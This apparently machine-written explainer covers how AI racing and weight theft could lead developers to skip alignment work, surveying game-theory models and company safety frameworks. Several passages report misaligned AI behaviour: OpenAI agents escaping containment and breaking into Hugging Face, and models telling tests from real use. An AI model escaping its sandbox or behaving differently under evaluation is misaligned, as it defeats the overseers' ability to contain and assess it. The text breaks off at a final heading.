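# Racing and Theft in Advanced AI Development: The Catastrophic Risk of Skipping Alignment Work

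## What racing, theft and alignment work mean

Racing and theft could each bring a very powerful AI system into use before anyone has done enough work to make it safe. Developers in a race may cut that work short for fear that a rival will finish first. A thief may run a copied system without the staff and tools its developer used to control it. Most of the worry is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the mental work a skilled human can, and the even more capable systems that AGI might help build. People may be unable to correct a mistake made with systems this capable.

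Alignment work is the safety research, training and testing meant to make an AI system pursue the goals its developers intend. Fortune (2025) defined alignment more loosely, as keeping AI working toward human goals and values. The two definitions differ when a developer intends something harmful. An aligned system would still be dangerous in the hands of a dictator, because alignment work addresses only cases where a system does things that the people running it did not want.

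### How a developer makes a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable models of its time. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which draws on more than 100 experts, divides the development of such a model into six stages that overlap in practice. Developers can do safety work during most of these stages.

| Stage | What the developer does | Safety work that can enter here |
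|---|---|---|
| Data collection | Gathers and cleans text, images and other material, much of it from the internet | Removing harmful content and dangerous knowledge |
| Pre-training | Runs the model through billions or trillions of examples | Little; the aim is broad knowledge |
| Post-training | Refines the model with chosen examples, rewards and penalties | Rewarding the behaviour people want, and testing between rounds |
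| System integration | Adds a chat interface, web access and other tools | Filters that block harmful requests and answers |
| Deployment | Puts the system to work inside the company or sells access to it | Deciding whether it is ready, and for whom |
| Monitoring | Watches the system in use and updates it | Catching failures that the tests missed |

The model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple processing units with connections between them. Each connection has a strength, called a weight. When the model makes a mistake in training, an algorithm adjusts the weights so that the next attempt is slightly better. Pre-training repeats this for weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The result is a very large file of numbers, and anyone with a copy of it and enough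 chips can run the model.

Pre-training gives a model broad knowledge, but developers shape its behavior mainly in post-training. In one common method, people compare the model's answers and the developer trains it to give the kind they prefer. A copy of the weights includes the effects of this training, but not the developer's filters, monitoring, test results or staff experience.

Some post-training also makes the product more useful, so no company has a reason to skip all of it. Companies facing a deadline are more likely to cut back on work that customers never notice, such as a long search for deceptive behaviour or research into why a model acts as it does. Bengio and colleagues also report that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, so a short round of tests that finds no problems is weaker evidence of safety than it used to be.

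### The main terms

A race, in the strict sense, is a contest in which each developer gains by being first and can move faster by taking less care. Suppose two companies are each a month from finishing an AI that can do research on its own, and each could usefully spend two more months testing it. If the first to finish will win most of the market, both have a reason to skip the testing. If the tests took no time, the companies would still compete, but they would gain nothing by skipping them. Writers on international security use the word more loosely. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) does not hold its contributors to a common definition, and it cites an article that counts five races between the United States and China alone.

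A lead is how far the front developer is ahead of the next one, in capability or in months. It limits how careful the front developer can be without being overtaken. A company with a three-month lead can spend up to three months on extra alignment work and still finish first.

Theft means taking weights or secret methods without permission. It includes an employee copying a model's weights to a private drive and selling them, and an intelligence service breaking into a company's network to read how to train the next model. Stolen weights are ready to run, while a thief who has only the methods must still pay for a training run but can then build further models the same way.

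Distillation is training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher, to give the student some of the teacher's abilities. Developers do this lawfully with their own models. The Chinese company DeepSeek used outputs from its reasoning model R1 to fine-tune another of its models, V3, reportedly for about $10,000. Distillation is unauthorised when, for example, a company puts thousands of questions to a rival's paid service and trains on the answers in breach of the rival's terms. This counts separately from theft because it copies the model's outputs without taking its weights. Bengio and colleagues note that some researchers have distilled strong abilities from as few as 1,000 examples. They add that distillation alone cannot surpass the best existing model, because it needs a teacher, but that it spreads advanced abilities faster, even from models whose weights are kept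 secret.

Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their intentions. In August 2026 OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves) escaped the environment meant to contain them and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused parts of its frontier development, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). The incident was milder than a full loss of control, in which no such response would work.

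Catastrophe here means harm on the scale of killing or permanently disempowering a large share of humanity. Disempowerment need not involve deaths. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) separates the date when AI systems are visibly in charge from the date when everyone is dead, and AI control alone would be a catastrophe if people could never reverse it. Loss of control and catastrophe can also occur separately. A weak system might run outside human control on a few servers and do little damage, while a fully obedient one could help its owner make a biological weapon.

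### Two routes to the same danger

A developer can create the danger without any theft if it trains a powerful model, sees a rival close behind, and puts the model to work with the alignment work half done. Steven Adler, a safety researcher who had left OpenAI, said in Fortune in January 2025 that no lab had a solution to alignment and that faster racing made it less likely that anyone would find one in time. By September 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, was writing that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer, according to Axios. Neither man named a specific test that a company had skipped, so their statements are better evidence that the work is unfinished than that competition is the cause.

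In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Miles Brundage argues that fierce rivalry already leads companies to neglect safety and security, and that the consequences will grow as systems become more capable. Sarah Kreps sees a larger danger in a long, uncertain period before AGI, when states could misjudge one another and go to war. She argues that a faster and more open race could shorten that period. If she is right, slowing down raises a risk of war that Brundage's argument leaves out, but a system built in a hurry could still be unsafe.

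The second route is theft, and here the original developer may have been careful throughout. The stolen weights carry the effects of post-training, unless the thief copied them before that stage or trains those effects away. The thief does not get the developer's monitoring or the people who know where the model tends to fail. Bengio and colleagues describe a similar problem with models whose weights the developers publish: nobody can recall them, users can remove the safeguards more easily, and the models can run where no one is monitoring them. The same is true of a stolen copy. The thief may also have no instructions for it and, unlike a racing developer, may not know which tests were left out.

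Racing and theft need different remedies, because an agreement among companies to slow down would not prevent theft, and better security would not stop companies from rushing. Each can also make the other worse. For example, if a rival steals a developer's weights, the developer loses its lead and the time it had for alignment work. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) judge in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that companies are not on track to align an AI able to replace top AI researchers, and that if an American company trains one soon, China could probably steal the training recipe and perhaps the weights.

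### Where the worry came from

Being first to build advanced AI seems so important because of an idea that Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues trace to 1965 in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. That year, the mathematician I. J. Good suggested that machines would eventually become able to improve their own intelligence. Each improvement would help them find the next, and they would soon far surpass human intelligence. Good called this an intelligence explosion. If it happened quickly, a lead of a few months could become permanent.

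Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), in *Artificial intelligence as a positive and negative factor in global risk*, considered what this could mean for safety. He described a possible first-mover effect, in which the future depends mainly on the first machine intelligence to cross some threshold. He mainly warned against overconfidence, arguing that people conclude too early that they understand AI, and that pressure and uncertainty make their biases worse. Together, these points form an early version of the present worry that the first system matters most and that people in a hurry are the most likely to misjudge it. Nick Bostrom, who co-edited the book containing the chapter, later co-wrote one of the formal models of an AI race discussed in the next section.

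In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI warned that late-stage AGI development could become "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI before OpenAI did, the company promised to stop competing with that project and start helping it. OpenAI gave a better-than-even chance of success within two years as a typical trigger and left the details to case-by-case agreements. It didn't specify who would decide whether a rival was safety-conscious enough, so it could keep racing without plainly breaking its promise. OpenAI's later post *Planning for AGI and beyond* cited the clause again and added that the ratio of safety progress to capability progress should increase. The clause was still on OpenAI's website in June 2026. The essay *Their principles* criticizes a newer statement of OpenAI's principles as a retreat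 because the term AGI appears only twice in it, compared with 12 times in the Charter, though word counts are weak evidence of what a company will do.

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025) turned the idea into a story with specific dates. It has two endings, a "race" and a "slowdown", which start from roughly the same premises.

### Who is competing, and how soon

*Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) describes the frontier at the end of 2026 as largely a contest among three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. xAI, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia also build models. In China, AI capability is spread across dozens of firms, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Z.ai, Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent. Even Meituan, a food-delivery company, released a strong model in June 2026, trained entirely on Chinese chips.

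Commentators disagree about whether the American lead over China is weeks or months. Gul says that American companies aim for AGI while China focuses more on practical uses, which would mean the race to AGI is mostly among American companies. But strong Chinese models tend to appear without warning, so an American company cannot be sure how long its lead is.

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, expects the decisive period very soon. Its milestone is the superhuman AI researcher, reached roughly when a company would rather rely on AI alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. On 10 November 2026, Lifland and colleagues wrote that they all now think this will likely happen in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. Three months earlier, the one who expected it soonest had given even odds of it happening before 2029. In November they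 also gave a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

The biggest reason for the change was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, and would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up, which Lifland and colleagues converted into a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI (2^0.8 ≈ 1.7). In their previous forecasts, even the most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance of so large an effect by November. Simple extrapolations from the new figure and from Anthropic's own data put the milestone between July 2027 and mid-2028.

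Outsiders cannot check much of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that it could speed up other developers. METR also said that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations.

Mowshowitz accepts the direction of the update but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He would be surprised, but not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028 without a slowdown. Even his more cautious estimate puts the field near the two-year trigger in OpenAI's Charter, although an AI that replaces AI researchers is narrower than AGI.

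*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), from the Forecasting Research Institute, gives a much later date. The institute asked when most of its panel would agree that AGI exists, meaning AI that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert thought this was 80% likely to happen before 2100 and, assuming it does, said 2050. Superforecasters, people with strong records of prediction, said 2047. The definition explains part of the gap, since AI could take over AI research years before it met that standard in every office job. The panel also answered in April and May 2026, before METR's report, and AI was already close to the panel's forecast for the end of the year. The median expert expected the best model to complete software tasks of about 3.4 hours with 80% success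 by then. METR measured 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model on 8 May, while the survey was still open.

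## How competition leads developers to take more risk

If AI that can replace top researchers is only a year or two away, much depends on how careful the leading developers will be with rivals close behind. Economists and AI researchers have studied this with game theory. In their models, each competitor makes a choice, such as how much safety work to do, and gets a payoff that depends on what everyone chooses. They then look for an equilibrium, a set of choices in which no competitor would gain by changing only its own, even if it dislikes the outcome.

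Models like these are useful for checking whether an argument about racing is logically consistent and which assumptions it depends on. They give poor estimates of the size of the risk because the modelers choose most of the numbers.

### Safety as a handicap

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents one of the simplest models, in which n teams try to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, which is a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Each team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The probability that the AI works as intended equals the winner's safety level; otherwise, it causes a disaster. *Racing to the Precipice* does not specify how large the disaster is.

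A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Capabilities range from 0 to μ, so a higher μ means that capability matters more compared with risk-taking. Skipping every precaution adds one point to a team's score, which is a small gain if μ is 10. If μ is 0.5, the weakest team can beat a careful leader by taking no precautions.

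Suppose that nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the real situation in 2013, when researchers knew their own resources but not how hard AI would be to build. All the teams then choose the same safety level s, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, it gains something and loses something:

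- Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Its own win is worth s and a rival's win is worth s(1 − e), so replacing a rival's win with its own is worth the difference, se. The expected gain is εse/μ.
- It would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in those cases it now runs an extra risk ε of disaster. The expected loss is ε/n.

Teams keep cutting safety, s, until the gain equals the loss. This happens when se/μ = 1/n, where e is the enmity between teams, μ is the importance of capability, and n is the number of teams. Safety is then s = μ/(en), so the risk of disaster is 1 − μ/(en), or zero if μ is at least en. The risk grows with the number of teams and their enmity, and shrinks as capability becomes more important.

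If every team can see every other team's capability, the leader wants to be as careful as it can without tempting the runner-up to overtake. To overtake a leader with safety level s and a capability advantage of Δ, the runner-up must lower its own safety to just under s − Δ, so its AI would work with a probability of about s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, its payoff is s(1 − e). Overtaking is therefore not worth the risk as long as s − Δ ≤ s(1 − e), or equivalently s ≤ Δ/e. The leader sets its safety level at this limit, its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

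With e = 1 and μ = 1, the leader's safety level equals its lead. Two random numbers between 0 and 1 are a third apart on average, so with two teams the average safety level is 1/3 and the risk is 2/3. If the teams had no information, the risk would be 1/2. With five teams, the average gap between the top two is 1/6, so the risk is 5/6, compared with 4/5 without information.

Armstrong and colleagues also solved a case in which each team knows its own capability but not its rivals', which is probably closest to the position of companies today. Their formulas give these risks:

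| Teams | Enmity e | Capability range μ | Nobody knows anything | Each team knows its own capability | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Risk is lowest in every case compared when teams know neither their own capability nor their rivals', because they cannot tell when cutting corners would help them win. Once each team knows its own capability, sharing that knowledge with rivals can raise or lower the risk. When teams know only their own capability, only weak teams take large risks, so the winner is dangerous only if every team is weak. When they also know their rivals' capabilities, the winner is dangerous whenever the runner-up is close. If capability matters a great deal to who wins, a close runner-up is much more likely than a field of weak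 teams, so sharing knowledge raises the risk. In that situation, adding a team can lower the risk if capabilities are private, because a larger field is more likely to include a strong team.

The model makes the strong assumption that the team with the highest score always wins, however small its advantage. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024) instead modeled a race in which better performance only improves a team's odds of winning. They call a race more decisive when a small advantage raises the chance of victory by more, and found that more decisive races are usually more dangerous.

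They also found that information about rivals can make a race safer or more dangerous, because states compete less when they learn they are far apart but cut corners to get ahead when they learn they are level. In a very decisive race, the danger from close rivals outweighs the benefit, and the 2013 result holds. In a less decisive race, it is safer for states to know one another's capabilities than to keep them secret. Whether AI companies would be safer if they disclosed their progress therefore depends partly on how much a small lead is worth. In an intelligence explosion, a small lead might decide the contest, which would make disclosure more dangerous.

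### More firms, and a prize with negative value

Companies have limited staff and chips, so whatever they use for speed is unavailable for safety. They usually give up safety in this way rather than by trading it directly for speed. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) builds its model around this choice. In the model, a firm that spends more on speed is more likely to reach AGI first, and a firm that spends more on safety is less likely to cause "doom" but takes longer to finish.

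They found that dividing the same total resources among more firms makes the whole industry faster and more dangerous, because the firms move resources from safety to speed. They also found that when the number of firms exceeds a critical level, the expected value to a firm of achieving AGI changes from positive to negative, but the firms still race.

A hypothetical example shows how taking more risk can be rational. Suppose a working AGI is worth 100 to the firm that builds it, every firm would lose 100 in a catastrophe, and whichever firm wins has a 60% chance of causing one. The winner's expected payoff is 0.4 × 100 − 0.6 × 100 = −20. A firm that drops out while an equally careless rival carries on can expect −60. Every firm would be better off if nobody built the system, but each would rather win than have a rival win.

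Wioletta Dziuda, one of the economists, said in an article by UChicago Harris (2026), the University of Chicago's public policy school, that firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins". She and her co-authors think this helps explain why some company leaders warn about advanced AI and call for regulation while investing billions in building it. But a company that wanted regulation to burden smaller competitors would behave in much the same way, so this behavior is consistent with their model but doesn't confirm it.

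The cutoff also matters for proposals to limit developers' access to chips. In the model, giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on risk changes direction at the cutoff. When there are few firms, they may use part of the extra resources for safety, so taking resources away could make the outcome more dangerous. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues therefore see more promise in having fewer, better-funded firms than in always restricting everyone's resources.

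### When a racing firm stops

The models above reduce a race to one choice of safety level or budget, but in practice a company can reassess the risk as it goes and decide whether to continue. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that keep improving their technology until each decides to stop for good. Each firm's profits rise with its own technology and fall with its rival's. Development carries a hazard, which is the chance per unit of time that a disaster happens, given that it has not happened yet. The disaster permanently wipes out all profits, and Fudenberg and Koh mainly have in mind the extinction of the industry. The hazard depends on the more advanced firm's technology and lasts until both firms have stopped.

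A little more development raises all of a firm's future profits by some percentage but also exposes them to the hazard, so at each moment the firm can compare the two rates. If another month of work would raise future profits by 3%, the firm should continue while the hazard is 2% a month and stop when it reaches 3%. The discount rate does not affect this comparison, so even a very patient firm continues until the hazard equals the gain.

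The gain depends on what the rival has done, and Fudenberg and Koh use this to derive a lower and an upper bound on how far the technology goes. The lower bound is the point at which a monopolist would stop. The upper bound is the point at which a firm would stop if it were level with its rival and assumed that the rival would never improve again. Such a firm overestimates what it could gain by pulling ahead, so if even this firm would stop, continuing makes no sense. If each firm can see immediately when the other stops, neither goes past the upper bound, because a firm that stops there knows that its rival will stop too.

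In one example, the hazard doubles about every 1.7 units of technology. If each firm's market share did not depend on how advanced it was, both would stop at a technology level of 1.0. When the more advanced firm gets a larger share, they still stop, but somewhere between 1.9 and 3.5. At the upper end, the hazard is 2.7 times what it would be without competition for market share.

Two competing firms may not stop improving their AI systems if each is slow to notice that the other has stopped. The firm that stops first loses business to a rival that is still improving, and the hazard continues until the rival notices and stops too. Each firm would therefore rather stop second. If each takes long enough to notice, neither has a reason to stop first, and both may race until there is a disaster. If they notice quickly, they go past the upper bound by an amount roughly proportional to the average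 delay.

A delay in noticing that a rival has stopped racing may not be a large problem by itself. In the paper's main numerical example, endless racing can sustain itself only if that delay averages more than 15 units of time. The hazard in that example would cause a disaster after one unit on average.

Distrust does more harm. Fudenberg and Koh also let each firm suspect that its rival is of a kind that will never stop, whatever the danger. In the same example, with an average delay of two units, their formulas give the following results:

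- If each firm thinks there is less than about a 9% chance that the other is willing to stop, both race until disaster in every equilibrium.
- Between about 9% and 17%, the firms may either stop together or race forever, depending on what each expects of the other.
- Above about 17%, racing forever becomes unlikely if both are in fact willing to stop. At 50%, the chance of it is at most about 4%.

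These thresholds are low because continuing is worth little when a disaster is close. If the hazard were smaller, the firms would need more trust in each other to stop. If one firm will in fact never stop, the other's restraint does not prevent the disaster.

Faster detection can at first make firms less likely to stop. If a firm can quickly confirm that its rival has stopped, it has more reason to wait for confirmation before stopping itself, and if both firms wait, both continue. In the example, if each gives the other about an 8% chance of being willing to stop, they can agree to stop together if the average delay exceeds about 2.3 units. With a shorter delay, they can no longer sustain that agreement, and stopping first is not worthwhile until the delay is below about 0.6 units.

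Some company leaders have described a situation like the one in the model, where each firm would stop if the other did. Fudenberg and Koh quote Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who both said in January 2026 that they would favour a pause if every competitor paused too. Amodei added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. The model may understate the problem, because its firms can never restart once they stop. A real company could resume after a pause, so its rivals would have to keep watching it.

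### What a month of delay is worth

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) quantifies the difference between a race and a common rule that limits how fast all competitors can develop AI. The model covers a "takeoff period" that begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. A catastrophe in this model is a failure or loss of control that destroys the value of every lab.

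Each lab decides how much of its computing power to devote to making its models more capable. The hazard rises as models become more capable and improve faster, and it falls as the labs learn more about safety. A year of safety research at the normal rate cuts the hazard at every later stage by about 64%. Slowing down gives the labs more time to learn before they build the most dangerous systems, but it also means more months with systems that are already dangerous. Gan defines the value of a month as the net reduction in total hazard from one more month of delay.

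Under a common rule, the labs keep slowing down as long as the value of another month of slowdown is greater than r, the monthly discount rate. A racing lab accepts another month only if its value is at least Nr + κ(N − 1)π, where N is the number of labs. With three labs, this threshold is 3r + 2κπ.

| Part | Percent per month | What it stands for |
|---|---|---|
| r | 0.25 | The cost of getting the rewards a month later, which also applies under a common rule |
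| (N − 1)r | 0.50 | The effect of waiting alone. A single lab's delay removes only a third of the hazard that a delay by all three would remove, but the lab still pays the full cost of waiting |
| κ(N − 1)π | 7.5 | The contest. N − 1 is the number of rivals, π is the share of the industry's value that goes to the winner (0.5), and κ is how much a month's head start improves a lab's odds (0.075) |

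Together these come to about 8.3% a month, 33 times the 0.25% that applies under a common rule. The contest is by far the largest part, even though at this value of κ a lab a year ahead of two rivals that are level with each other has only a 55% chance of winning the prize.

Gan then worked out what happens in several cases:

| Case | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of the takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
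|---|---|---|---|
| Three racing labs | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Two racing labs | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Four or five racing labs | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Three labs, if speed did not affect who wins | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule with a delay of at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

The inputs to this table are judgments and assumptions, not measurements. The 18 months and the 75% are judgments from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. Gan assumed that racing labs would put half of their computing power into capability research and chose the value of κ that makes them do so. The first row is therefore a starting point, not a prediction. Gan uses the model to calculate how much a common rule would help if that starting point were correct.

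The result for the common rule is also extreme, since labs that spend 0.06% of their computing power on capability research have nearly stopped doing it. This is possible in the model because it leaves out the labs' income from customers and what the public would gain from better AI. The last row is probably closer to what a government could achieve, and it still leaves a 47% chance of catastrophe.

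Gan repeated the calculation with a 25% chance of catastrophe at full speed. A common rule then lowers the risk to about 4%, and a racing lab requires 6.9 times as much benefit from a month of delay as the rule does. Racing is still riskier than coordination, but the gap falls from 69 percentage points to 21. Removing the contest closes 91% of the gap in the 75% case and 69% in the 25% case. But if each lab already counted all the hazard from its own research, removing the contest as well would close only 39% and 20%. The contest and the uncounted hazard multiply each other's effects, so no single figure describes how much of the danger comes from the contest.

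The most important assumption in Gan's model is that AI becomes safer with time. If the labs learned nothing about safety over time, waiting would only prolong their exposure, and even a common rule would not slow them down. People disagree about this assumption outside the model too. Those who think researchers can learn to align a powerful system only by working with one will expect less from an early delay than those who think steady progress is possible beforehand.

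Labs still face pressure to go faster even when they do more safety work. In Gan's model, raising every lab's safety share from 5% to 25% of its computing power cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 54%. The labs responded to the lower danger by racing harder, putting all their remaining computing power into capability research. With the same 25% safety share under a common rule, the risk was about 4%.

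One careful lab reduces the risk, but much less than a rule for everyone. If a single lab slows to the pace of the common rule, its two rivals cut their research from 50% to 35% of their computing power, and the risk falls from 75% to 57%, about a quarter of the reduction the common rule achieves. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful about such commitments because, in their model, when one firm convincingly commits to more safety, its rivals slow down too, and all of them can end up better off. Gan finds that rivals may instead respond to a slight slowdown by speeding up if the prize is small compared with what each lab would keep anyway.

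### Reasons to wait

Competition does not always make firms hurry. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, studied two firms that can each release an AI system now or later. A firm that releases now finds out whether its system is safe and, if it is, keeps a larger market share afterwards. A firm that waits can test its system privately, though the tests may miss a fault, and can watch what happens to its rival. Because firms build their systems in similar ways, a rival's accident suggests that a firm's own system may also be unsafe.

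If the tests are perfect, a firm learns nothing extra from its rival, and two amounts decide what happens: the loss that a firm can expect at first if it releases early, and its later gain from having been first. There are three possible results:

- If the gain is larger than the loss, both firms release early, even though they would make more money in total by waiting.
- If the gain is between half the loss and the whole loss, either both release early or both wait. Two firms that release together share the market and therefore the early loss, so each is more willing to release if it expects the other to do so. The authors describe this as a race driven by fear of missing out.
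- If the gain is less than half the loss, both wait.

If the tests are imperfect, each firm may prefer to wait and learn from the other's release whether the technology is safe. Fewer firms then release early than would be best for the two of them together. As the chance of an unsafe system increases, the model's outcome changes from a race to too few early releases, and then to neither firm releasing early, whether they compete or cooperate.

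This is good evidence that competition can encourage caution about ordinary accidents. It applies less well to a catastrophe, because Choi and colleagues assume that a firm can withdraw an unsafe system after one period, which ends the harm. A rival firm cannot learn from an accident that destroys it or leaves nobody able to switch the system off.

A developer that is far behind may also have little reason to gamble. *Safety Not Guaranteed* models competition between a leading state and a weaker one. If the two are only moderately hostile, or the weaker state is not very capable, the weaker state uses a risky technology only if it catches up with the leader. This fits Armstrong and colleagues' finding that closely matched rivals and bitter ones are the most dangerous.

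Greater danger can lead firms to stop. In the model by Fudenberg and Koh, a higher hazard lowers both the upper and the lower bound, so the technology does not go as far before the firms give up. In their example with delayed news, a higher hazard also makes cooperation easier, because a firm has less to gain from a race that will probably soon end in disaster.

### The "suicide region"

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reached the opposite conclusion, that a larger disaster does not discourage anyone from racing. In this model two states compete to deploy an AGI worth V. Deploying it costs I, and it is safe with probability π. If it is not safe, both states lose D. The state that deploys second gets a share S of the benefits, which Tan expects to be close to zero. The payoffs are:

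- Leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I
- Follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

The expected loss from the disaster, (1 − π)D, is the same whether a state leads or follows, so it cancels out when the state compares the two. The state prefers to lead once V is greater than I / ((1 − 2S)π), however large the disaster would be. The size of the disaster does affect whether deployment is worth doing at all, which requires V to be greater than (I + (1 − π)D) / ((1 − S)π). When V is between the two thresholds, a state deploys even though it expects a net loss. Tan calls this range the suicide region.

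For example, let S = 0, I = 1 and π = 0.5. A state prefers leading to following once V is greater than 2. If the disaster causes a loss of 10, deployment is worthwhile only when V is greater than 12, so the suicide region runs from 2 to 12. If the loss is 100, the region runs from 2 to 102. A worse disaster therefore widens the range of V in which states deploy when they should not, without making them less eager to deploy.

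Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence. A state that does not launch a first strike can expect to survive, so the more destructive a war would be, the stronger its reason to hold back. But a state that holds back from deploying AGI is still exposed to its rival's mistakes. If the two states had to share the benefits equally, neither would gain by leading and the suicide region would disappear. The danger in this model, as in Gan's, therefore depends on how much the winner can keep for itself.

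The cancellation follows from comparing only two outcomes, in which one state or the other deploys. It leaves out the case in which both hold back and nobody suffers the disaster. Tan defends this omission by arguing that the race is already under way, so each side has to assume that the other will continue. Tan also reports that Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) reached a different result for states that have not yet started racing. In their model, mutual restraint is stable when the harm from a misaligned AGI is greater than the advantage of being first.

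The same difference separates Tan's model from Fudenberg and Koh's, in which firms stop mid-race because each can see the other stop and knows that the other will respond to what it does. A larger disaster gives a developer a reason for restraint only if it believes that its own restraint could prevent the disaster. Tan's model also compares payoffs at a single moment, so a state cannot weigh the advantage of deploying today against another month of alignment work that would make its own system safer. This leaves out one of the main reasons for a developer with a comfortable lead to wait.

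Two rival developers can each believe that they are the more careful one, although they cannot both be right. Let π be a developer's estimate of the chance that its own system would be safe, π′ its lower estimate for the rival's system, and D the harm from a disaster. For a developer who believes it is more careful, D no longer cancels out, and deploying first is worth an extra D(π − π′), which Tan calls the saviour premium. If D is 100 and the developer thinks its own system is 60% likely to be safe and its rival's 50%, the premium is 10. The premium grows with D, so the developers who worry most about catastrophe may be in the greatest hurry to deploy.

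## Evidence that competition reduces safety work

The models above predict that closely matched rivals will cut safety work. The evidence on this comes from what AI companies have done and the reasons they gave, and from games in which people play competing developers. Companies make real decisions, but usually for several reasons at once, and nobody can rerun the industry without competition to see whether they would have been more careful. Researchers can control the incentives in a game, but the players have little or nothing to lose.

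### Safety promises that depend on rivals

Many leading developers have a frontier safety framework, a policy on how the company will test its most capable models and what it will do if they prove dangerous. At least 12 companies had published or announced one by November 2025, more than half of them that year, according to *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). Many of the measures are voluntary, so a company can drop them when they become expensive.

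Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in September 2023. The first version set capability levels and the safeguards each level required. Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put the safeguards in place before reaching the next level, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains. Anthropic dropped that promise in version 3.0, on 24 February 2026.

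Anthropic gave competition as one of its reasons for narrowing its AI safety pledge. It argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Shapero (2026), in *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*, reports that the company had expected an industry consensus on the risks to emerge, and also cited the lack of one. Firstpost quotes a statement to Business Insider in which Anthropic cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

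This is the clearest case in the companies' record, because Anthropic itself named competition as a cause. But a company would rather blame its rivals than say that a promise had become too burdensome. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz thinks that blaming competitive pressure oversimplifies the decision but is not wrong. He adds that many outsiders who follow the company closely believe it broke its commitments. Removing a promise also does not prove that Anthropic did less safety work afterwards.

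In Gan's model, even one lab slowing down lowers the risk of catastrophe, which weakens Anthropic's argument that a lone pause could make the world less safe. Such a pause could still do so if the careful company lost its influence over the others and gained little safety in return. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, separates recommendations for the whole industry from the company's own plans and has an appendix called "Commitments Related to Competitors".

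*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a similar condition from OpenAI's framework. If another developer releases a model with dangerous capabilities and without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower the safeguards it requires in that area. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm what the rival has done. To avoid what it calls "a race to the bottom on safety", it must also keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's and share information to support that claim.

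A reasonable argument for the clause is that once a rival's unprotected model can help someone build a weapon, blocking the same help in OpenAI's model prevents less harm. But the clause also lets the least careful developer set the standard for everyone else, since OpenAI only has to keep its safeguards somewhat stronger than that developer's. The clause therefore makes competition a stated reason for weakening safeguards in the future, though it is not by itself evidence that OpenAI has ever weakened any.

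The evidence on testing time is more direct, but the motive is less certain. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had given staff and outside testers only days to look for dangers in its newest models, compared with months for some earlier ones. People familiar with the process linked the change to pressure to release models quickly and stay ahead. OpenAI said it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them. Automation could explain some of the difference, so there is good reason to suspect competition, but it hasn't been established as the cause.

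### The Hugging Face break-in

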